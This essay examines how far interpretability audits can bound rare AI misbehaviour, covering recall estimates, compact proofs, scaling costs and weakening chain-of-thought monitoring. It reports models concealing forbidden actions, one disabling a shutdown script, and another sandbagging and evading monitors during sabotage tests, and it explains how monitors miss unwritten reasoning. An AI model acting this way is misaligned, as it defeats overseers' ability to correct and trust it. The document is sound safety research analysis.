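These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But the behaviours that worry people most may be very rare. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview covered up forbidden actions in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Even with perfect recall, an audit of 10,000 of those interactions would have had at least a 90% chance of finding no cases. To show that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million replies, an auditor with a recall of 60% would need to check five million replies and find no cases.

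### How well anyone knows the recall

The bound is only as reliable as the auditor's estimate of s, which has to come from known cases. Suppose an audit finds 14 of 14 planted behaviours. An audit that finds each behaviour with probability s finds all 14 with probability s¹⁴, which is 5% when s is about 0.81. The auditor can therefore claim, with one-sided 95% confidence, only that the recall is at least about 81%. A single miss would lower that figure to about 70%. Claiming a recall of at least 95% would require 59 successes in 59 attempts.

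The attempts also have to be independent. Success on all 56 AuditBench models, which share 14 behaviours, would be less convincing than success on 56 models with unrelated behaviours.

Auditing games measure how often an audit identifies the problem with a whole model, whereas the s in the formula for p is the share of individual bad replies that a tool detects. An auditor shouldn't substitute one for the other. A tool could miss most of a model's deceptive replies and still catch enough to expose the model. It could also detect deceptive replies well in general but fail completely on one model.

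How much a clean result should lower an auditor's suspicion of a whole model depends partly on the audit's recall, the share of models with hidden objectives that it identifies. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective and that the audit never raises a false alarm. With a recall of 81%, it identifies 162 of the 200 and passes the other 38 along with the 800 harmless models. A model that passes then has a 4.5% chance of having a hidden objective, compared with 20% before the audit. With a recall of 15%, the top of the range for NLA investigators without training data, the audit identifies only 30, and a model that passes still has a 17.5% chance. The starting figure of 20% is invented, and an auditor would have to estimate it for a real model using judgement.

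### Assumptions that real audits break

The formula for p assumes that the auditor drew the replies at random from the use that the claim is about. Safety tests usually consist of difficult scenarios that somebody wrote, so a clean result on them puts no limit on the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. This can reveal failures that random sampling would miss, but finding nothing doesn't limit the rate either, because the agents didn't choose the situations at random. Sampling real traffic solves this problem for past use, but people may later use the model differently.

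The formula also treats the replies as independent. If the 10,000 clean replies are 100 replies to each of 100 scenarios, and whether the model misbehaves depends entirely on the scenario, the auditor has in effect tested only 100 cases. Even if the tool detects the behaviour in every scenario that triggers it, the bound is 3% of scenarios, 60 times weaker than 0.05%.

Test recognition is a more serious difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on 100 honeypots, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such behaviour, but the rate rose to as much as 9% when Anthropic suppressed the "test" signal. The bound applies only when the model can recognise these tests. Nanda and colleagues put the rate under suppression at roughly 8% and describe it as misalignment the model really had. This goes further than the evidence, since suppression may also have damaged the model's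 judgement.

Test recognition doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In a recent study, OpenAI examined models that often reason about what a test is trying to measure, a habit it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. But an auditor can't correct for test recognition with a fixed safety margin, because the direction of the error varies.

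The last assumption is that the recall s measured on known cases also applies to unknown ones. The lie probes of Goyal and colleagues, for example, did much worse on new kinds of lie. If a tool finds 90% of one kind of deception and none of another, 3 / (s·n) gives no bound for the second kind, however many replies the auditor examines. Anything that makes a tool miss cases, such as an unread layer or an untested concept, lowers s for some kinds of behaviour, possibly to zero, and an auditor who knows only the average recall would not see this.

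Auditors can also lower the recall themselves. If an auditor raises the threshold after each false alarm, the alarms will eventually stop, but the tool will also miss more real cases. The auditor then has to measure the recall again at the final threshold. If people review the flags, the recall also has to be measured after their review, because a reviewer can wrongly dismiss a real case.

An auditor who finds nothing can therefore defend only a narrow claim. The auditor might report that a tool found no replies of two named kinds among 10,000 drawn at random from one month's traffic, and that it had found 60% of known replies of those kinds. The report could then conclude that such replies probably made up less than 0.05% of that month's traffic. A statement that the model "showed no signs of deception" would leave out the kinds of reply covered, the sample, and the tool's detection rate,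 which readers need to judge the result.

### Proofs of performance

A mathematical proof could cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross and colleagues introduced one approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers write a program called a verifier, which takes a model's weights and an explanation of how the model works. It returns a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy on a specified set of inputs.

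The simplest proof is to run the model on every input, which requires no explanation of how the model works. Suppose a model has to pick the largest of four numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 63. A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens, too many for any computer to run.

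An explanation can make the proof shorter. In a simplified case, suppose researchers find that the model's attention layer gives the most weight to the largest number, and that the model then outputs whichever number has the most weight. The verifier could check that each number gets a large enough advantage over every smaller one, which takes about 2,000 comparisons. It could then check that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. If every check passes, the model is right on all 16.8 million inputs. If the explanation is wrong, the comparisons fail and the guaranteed accuracy drops, but the lower guarantee is still true. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the bound can also be used to test the explanation.

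They tested the method on a task like this one, using transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies to the output, and the proofs gave them no new kind of insight into the models. They leave larger models, MLP layers and more complex tasks to future work. These models are so much simpler than a commercial one that compact proofs currently have no direct use in an audit.

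The main obstacle Gross and colleagues identify is that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, and the explanation leaves out ten small effects, each of which can raise or lower the lead by 1.2. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all ten lower the lead, by a total of 12 points, so it cannot certify the answer. If the effects were random and independent, all ten would lower the lead on only about one input in 1,000, so the model would almost always be right. Larger models have many more such effects. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would be easier to obtain but no longer guarantees.

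Even a proof for a large model would cover only the property somebody had specified. Picking the largest number has an exact definition, but proving that a model doesn't deceive would require exact definitions of deception and of the inputs the proof covers. Theorists have also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could plant behaviours in a model that no auditor could feasibly detect.

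### The goal of a brain scan

Without proofs, auditors have to judge how much partial understanding is worth. In 2025 Amodei hoped for a check-up, similar to a "brain scan", with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including lying, the pursuit of power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected a dependable version that would work on very advanced AI to take longer, but said he would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years. He worried that extremely capable systems might arrive first, perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027.

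Five successes in five independent attempts would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an audit finds more than half of the problems of the kind tested. In auditing games, investigators with NLAs but no training data fell far short of that. The best AuditBench tool did succeed in more than half of its runs, but it was a black-box tool. At the end of 2026, there is little evidence that interpretability reliably detects most problems, and none of these results measures what share of unplanted problems it finds.

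Even an audit that reached the goal would not make a clean result reassuring by itself, because finding 60% of problems means missing 40%. Amodei compares the scan to MRI, which doctors use to guide treatment and later to check the result. For that purpose, a tool with moderate recall is useful whenever it finds something.

His policy proposals have also changed. In 2025 he thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it was unclear what a law should require. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he now wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. None of the five principles she lists depends specifically on interpretability.

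### One layer among several

Nanda does not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether superintelligent systems are safe, "with interpretability or otherwise". A sufficiently intelligent system could work around black-box tests. But he thinks people who see interpretability as the only way to detect deception are holding black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. He recommends a portfolio of methods, which might include interpretability, honeypots, and training a model to be more forthcoming.

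Nanda once had higher hopes for interpretability. Robert Wiblin interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours, and in Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". Nanda said in the interview that he had become a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. He does not want the field to shrink, but *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect anything else to do so either.

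Combining methods works well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each miss 40% of deceptive replies. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 6.4% of the replies. Now suppose all three methods miss the same 20% of replies for a common reason, such as the model recognising the test, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each still misses 40% overall, but all three miss about 21%. Adding more methods with the same weakness would not bring this below 20%.

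Audits should include interpretability because reading activations and reading text are likely to fail in somewhat different ways, as the classifier comparison by Cunningham and colleagues suggested. But nobody has shown that a model able to hide its intentions from someone reading its text would fail to hide them from a probe. Until someone does, an auditor shouldn't multiply the two methods' miss rates as if they were independent.

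### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress towards that goal. Many existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments. The remaining technical problems included features that are spread over several layers, and components that compensate when a researcher removes another component.

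They call the new approach "pragmatic interpretability". The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in hindsight thought it had relied too much on reconstruction error and not enough on useful tasks. Under the new approach, a project starts from a goal connected to safety and measures progress with a proxy task, a test with an objective result. Researchers try simple methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. When Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts.

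In one investigation, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal and knew that requesting the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and models in this setting sometimes did so even when told to allow the shutdown. This looked like a drive for self-preservation. The researchers found from the model's written reasoning, without needing its activations, that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

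The approach suited this case because the researchers had a specific behaviour to explain and could test their explanation by changing the prompt. An auditor who finds nothing has no such behaviour to explain. Pragmatic research can still help by measuring recall, and Nanda and colleagues regard auditing games as good proxy tasks. They also warn against optimising too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. An auditor who used its benchmark score as s would calculate a bound that was far too low.

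Critics think the team has given up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability methods have to compete with simpler black-box methods, only the research that wins the comparison survives, even if it adds little understanding. One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a similar objection, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. Another comment replies that the vast majority of progress comes from partial improvements.

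The critics have a point about audits that find nothing. A complete account of a network would let an auditor check directly that a particular computation was absent, even one made of harmless-looking parts. Estimates of recall can't replace that check for behaviours unlike any known case. But nobody knows whether such an account is achievable, and companies are deciding now whether to release their models. Nanda and colleagues describe the ambitious work as one of several approaches worth trying, and want to judge it by its results on useful tasks.

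Cammarata's work on neurons has since made some people more hopeful about fully understanding neural networks. Mowshowitz considers it an important advance but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team made a similar change a year after Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

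Nanda and colleagues stressed disappointing progress, while Lindsey gives more weight to urgent demand. Models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. A clean transcript may also become weaker evidence that nothing is wrong if more of a model's reasoning stays internal. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

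The team now concentrates on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and on monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words. Researchers investigating a cause start from a known incident, so they can rerun the transcript and test their explanations. A monitor, however, will find nothing most of the time. To judge how much a lack of findings shows, Anthropic would have to measure how often the monitor catches misalignment that the model's text does not reveal. Planted cases can give a first estimate, but for cases that arise on their own, researchers would need another way to confirm what the model concealed.

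## How the work changes as networks grow

Anthropic's monitor will also have to work on later models, which will probably be larger. Growth affects some steps of an audit much more than others. Two open models from Meta illustrate the differences, because Meta publishes their dimensions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 405 billion | 51-fold |
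| MLP layers | 32 | 126 | 3.9-fold |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4-fold |
| Neurons per layer | 14,336 | 53,248 | 3.7-fold |
| Neurons in total | 458,752 | 6,709,248 | 15-fold |
| Stream and neuron values per token | 589,824 | 8,773,632 | 15-fold |
| Weights in a linear probe on one layer | 4,097 | 16,385 | 4-fold |
| Numbers in a J-lens for every layer | 0.54 billion | 33.8 billion | 63-fold |

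Recording internal states remains manageable as networks grow. At two bytes per value, the recorded states for a 10,000-token transcript take up about 12 gigabytes for the smaller model and 175 gigabytes for the larger one. That is inconvenient, but anyone who can run the model can store them.

Describing every neuron, however, costs more as the network grows. The existing descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B cost about 4.6 cents each. At that price per pole, the smaller model's 917,504 poles would cost about $42,000 and the larger model's 13.4 million about $617,000. An agent that experiments on each neuron would cost more. Suppose it reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each pole. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that comes to $2 per pole, or $1.8 million for the smaller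 model and $26.8 million for the larger. A company that trains such models could pay this, but most outside auditors could not. A new model would also need new descriptions, although a fine-tuned version could probably keep many of the old ones.

A probe takes little extra work on a larger model. It needs one weight for each dimension of the stream, and the auditor can use the same number of labelled transcripts as before. Running the transcripts through the larger model takes about 50 times as much compute, but the auditor only has to do it once. In use, the probe does one multiplication for every 25 million or so that the larger model does, compared with one for every 2 million in the smaller model, so it accounts for a smaller share of the compute.

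The other tools lie between these extremes. An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study, so the compute it needs grows roughly with the number of parameters. For each layer, a J-lens needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of the stream's width. SAEs need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error in larger models. A single ablation still takes one run of the model, but the number of possible causes grows, and the number of combinations grows even faster. The larger Llama has about 210 times as many pairs of neurons as the smaller one.

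A clean result puts an upper bound of 3 / (s·n) on the rate of a behaviour, where s is the tool's recall and n is the number of replies. The bound doesn't depend directly on model size, so 10,000 clean replies from a large model limit the rate as tightly as 10,000 from a small one if recall is the same for both. An auditor would have to measure recall again on the larger model to check this.

### A smaller share but a larger number

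An auditor who wants to explain one answer doesn't need every neuron, because many contribute little on a given token. Tigges and colleagues kept a fixed number of the strongest activations in one model and measured a 2.9% rise in its loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) instead fixed the rise at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning all their neurons run on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

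In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise | Rise for each tenfold growth in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
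| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 3.7-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |

The last column, calculated from the nominal sizes, corrects for the different ranges the families cover, but the families still differ a good deal. A dense model ten times the size of the largest Gemma might need 1.3 million neurons per token at Gemma's rate of growth, or half a million at Granite's, and the data don't show which rate would apply to a model that large.

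Both sides of the argument about neurons can cite these results. Those who think, like Cammarata, that networks are already clean can argue that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token. A sceptic can answer that an auditor's workload depends on the number of neurons to read, not the percentage in use. At one second for each of 286,000 neurons, reading the largest Gemma's activity on a single token would take about 79 hours.

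The sceptic's figure is too pessimistic for most audits. Those 286,000 neurons preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text. An auditor usually wants to explain one behaviour, and the circuit for a particular behaviour can be much smaller. The share also makes a model look more readable than it is, because a neuron can be strongly active on very few tokens and still have several unrelated meanings. inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

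The study is an informal post on the forum LessWrong, with a longer write-up on the group's own site. It was the group's first post on LessWrong, and they ask readers, particularly those at Goodfire, to point out mistakes. The trend ran in the same direction in all four families, so until somebody repeats the measurements, its direction deserves more confidence than its size.

### Circuits in Chinchilla and later models

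Researchers asked early on whether circuit analysis would still work on larger networks. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes an attempt to apply it to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried to find out how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it finds the letter next to the correct answer once it has identified that answer's text.

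The researchers used activation patching and two other existing techniques. Logit attribution measures how much each component adds directly to the score of each possible answer. Displaying attention patterns shows which earlier tokens an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, draws on. All three techniques worked on a model of this size and led the researchers to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that determined the answer letter.

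These components were harder to explain than to find. For some "correct letter" heads, the researchers could describe what the head did using far fewer dimensions than it has, without losing any performance on ordinary questions. These heads seemed to represent something like "the third item in a list", which would pick out the letter C. But this explanation only partly accounted for what the heads did when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random ones, so an auditor who had tested it only on questions labelled A to D would have wrongly thought it complete.

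Later studies have examined more capable models, generally one prompt at a time. In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the Transformer Circuits Thread calls a lightweight production model. Researchers have since traced SAE features in Claude Opus 4.6 and connections between neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. They can therefore trace more kinds of behaviour than in 2023, but the Haiku graphs do not show how attention finds the right option in a multiple-choice question, which is the step researchers had tried to explain in the Chinchilla study.

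### Whether readings become more accurate

Larger models might be easier to read if they represented concepts more cleanly, which would offset some of the extra work of inspecting them. Probe results show no consistent trend with size. Noël's correlations between probe score and model size changed sign depending on how the prompts were worded. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on false denials of hazardous knowledge, the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, had the lowest and the highest scores, and a model with 24 billion scored in between. Differences in training and data evidently matter more than size over this range.

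The most encouraging evidence on descriptions comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These results depend on the company's own judgements of what counts as one meaning. However, Heap and colleagues found that label scores for trained and randomised networks were hardest to tell apart in the largest model they tested, so a good score may be less informative for large models.

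A description also has to be more exact if neurons become more specialised, as Cammarata's car neurons did in larger image models. If a neuron responded to only one kind of car, the label "cars" would be wrong about most cars. A fair comparison would therefore test descriptions against closely related inputs at every model size, using the same method and one family of models. Without such a comparison, an auditor should assume that an error rate measured on a small model is weak evidence of the error rate on a large one.

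### Mixture-of-experts layers

Networks also change in design as they grow. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called the router chooses which experts run on each token. Suppose a layer has 256 experts with 512 neurons each, and the router chooses eight. Only 4,096 of the layer's 131,072 neurons run on each token, so an auditor has few activations to record. But each expert runs on only 3% of the tokens on average, so the auditor needs about 32 times as much text to observe each neuron as often as in a dense layer.

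The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sent only computer code to one expert, every neuron in that expert would appear to be a code neuron, even if it would also have responded to other text. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they received, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting.

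The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the same explanation may not hold there. How sparse that model is depends on what one counts. Tigges and colleagues excluded the shared expert, which runs on every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

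### Long agent runs

Models that work as agents can run for hours, and every token adds more activations. A run of a million tokens on Llama 3.1 405B would produce nearly nine trillion stream and neuron values, or about 17.5 terabytes. An auditor would have to either choose which layers and tokens to keep before knowing where the problem is, or save the full transcript and recompute the activations later.

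False alarms also accumulate as transcripts get longer. Suppose a tool wrongly flags one token in 100,000. About 10% of harmless transcripts with 10,000 tokens would contain a false flag, but almost every harmless run of a million tokens would contain several. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme have tried another way to reduce the material, a preliminary method called turn-averaged sparse autoencoders (June 2026), which, judging by its name, works with averages over a turn of a conversation. Such averaging risks hiding a few harmful tokens among many harmless ones, as already seen with probes.

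Some systems also drop part of their reasoning from context as they run. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, describes Prefix Sliding, a technique that keeps the initial prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of the tokens between them. To reproduce the activations of such a run, an auditor would have to discard the same tokens at the same points.

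### Reasoning that is no longer written out

Until recently, auditors could get much of what they needed from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading it may be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the models' written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened in the Hugging Face incident. But Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers had already called this source of evidence "fragile".

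Monitoring a model's written reasoning has since become less reliable. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

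These tests were adversarial, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This limit will matter less if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

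*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study co-written by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. The study uses two measures, which the researchers call imperfect: how well a model solves problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that predicted text better before any further training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning.

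One relevant architectural change is the looped transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before producing a token. OpenAI used this method in part of Astra. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Each pass can be a step of reasoning that produces no text. Pachocki replied to critics that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The later study gives some support to both him and his critics, since it identifies both better text prediction and architecture as causes.

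Looping layers has mixed effects on an audit. If a model runs a block of ten layers eight times, it produces as many activations as 80 ordinary layers but has only ten layers of neurons to describe. Each description would have to be correct on every pass, because a neuron that detects a word on the first pass might have a different role on the eighth.

Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at reasoning without writing out the steps. The model's outputs also mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and it also relies on several other sources of evidence, including interpretability.

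cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic used it. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

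A high score is worded as a causal claim, but the judge assigned it by reading, and reading worked poorly for finding causes in the tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much recognising tests changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An intervention like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with random directions as a control, would address this objection more directly than a higher or lower percentage would.

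Auditors need internal evidence more when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, and OpenAI draws the same conclusion about auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. The unwritten steps still exist as activations that an auditor can save, and in short calculations the J-lens has shown intermediate results that the model never wrote. But activations don't become any easier to interpret when a model writes less of its reasoning, and researchers lose some of the evidence they would use to test the tools meant to replace that writing. They often use text to label examples for a probe, and they check NLA descriptions against it.

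### Agents that write the descriptions

One response to growth is to let AI agents do the work that people can't. Tigges and colleagues already do this for neurons, and Anthropic does it for whole transcripts. Agents can work in parallel, the price of a given level of ability has tended to fall, and better models should also be better at investigating.

Accuracy is a bigger problem than price. If 5% of the descriptions of Llama 3.1 405B's neuron poles were wrong, that would be about 670,000 errors. People can estimate the error rate with little work, because the sample they need doesn't grow with the network. Checking 400 randomly chosen descriptions would measure a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. But that sample would almost certainly miss a handful of neurons that matter for deception, and wrong descriptions of those neurons could lead auditors to the wrong overall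 conclusion.

Another agent will usually have to search the 13.4 million descriptions for the relevant ones. The investigating agent in AuditBench sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence, and more agents of the same kind might well have made the same mistake.

Using a model to investigate a similar model carries a further risk. If both learned from similar data, they may overlook the same things, and a model that tends to interpret ambiguous behaviour charitably would do so in every description it writes. A capable model might also conceal a problem in a related model, although none of the studies here tested this. An auditor can reduce these risks by using models from different developers, planting known errors among the descriptions, and having people check the neurons on which a conclusion depends.

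It is also unclear whether agents will let auditors catch up, because the same agents that describe one model also help build the next. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI speeds up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

### Models built to be readable

The alternative is to change the model so that there is less to decipher. OpenAI has done this with weight-sparse transformers, whose training forces most weights to zero. A neuron in Llama 3.1 405B has about 49,000 weights connecting it to the residual stream. If only one in a thousand were nonzero, a person could list the remaining 49 or so. Circuits in weight-sparse models are smaller and easier to separate from one another.

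OpenAI's researchers found that making the weights sparser made models easier to understand but worse at predicting text. They could not yet keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has several thousand times as many. Scattered zeros also save much less computing time than one might expect, because graphics chips are built to multiply full matrices. For now, sparse models are more useful for studying how circuits work than for replacing commercial systems.

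Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes making only some points in the computation readable. These checkpoints would hold concepts that people can understand without a separate tool, and the rest of the computation would depend on them. In Yang's example, a customer asks for a refund and the system must pass through a checkpoint containing the amount. If the amount is too high, an auditor or an automatic rule can correct it before the system pays. Written reasoning doesn't offer the same control, because the answer need not depend on the text.

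Yang argues that a network would lose too much if every direction had to stand for one concept, because it would have to give up superposition. With only a few checkpoints, the rest of the network could keep superposition. Cammarata would dispute the premise, but the case for checkpoints doesn't depend on it, because even if every neuron stood for one concept, there would be millions of neurons to read.

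The usefulness of such a design depends on whether information can bypass the checkpoints. If it can, the refund amount may look normal while something else determines what the system does. If all information has to pass through the checkpoints, the model can use only what their vocabulary can express. An auditor would see the amount but not why the system chose it, because an ordinary neural network still computes it.

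Yang presents no experiments and acknowledges that existing systems of this type have small neural components and narrow tasks. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down common-sense knowledge as rules, is a discouraging precedent for building a general vocabulary by hand. Yang suggests instead using data to help merge existing specialist vocabularies. It is also unclear where exact rules, which suit things like formal syntax, should give way to judgements of similarity, which suit neural networks.

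Commercial pressure currently favours designs that are harder to read. Looping saves computing power, whereas sparse weights and readable checkpoints reduce capability or flexibility, and a company that adopted them on its own would be the only one to take that loss. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made a similar point about Astra, telling Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring written reasoning, with detailed technical specifications.
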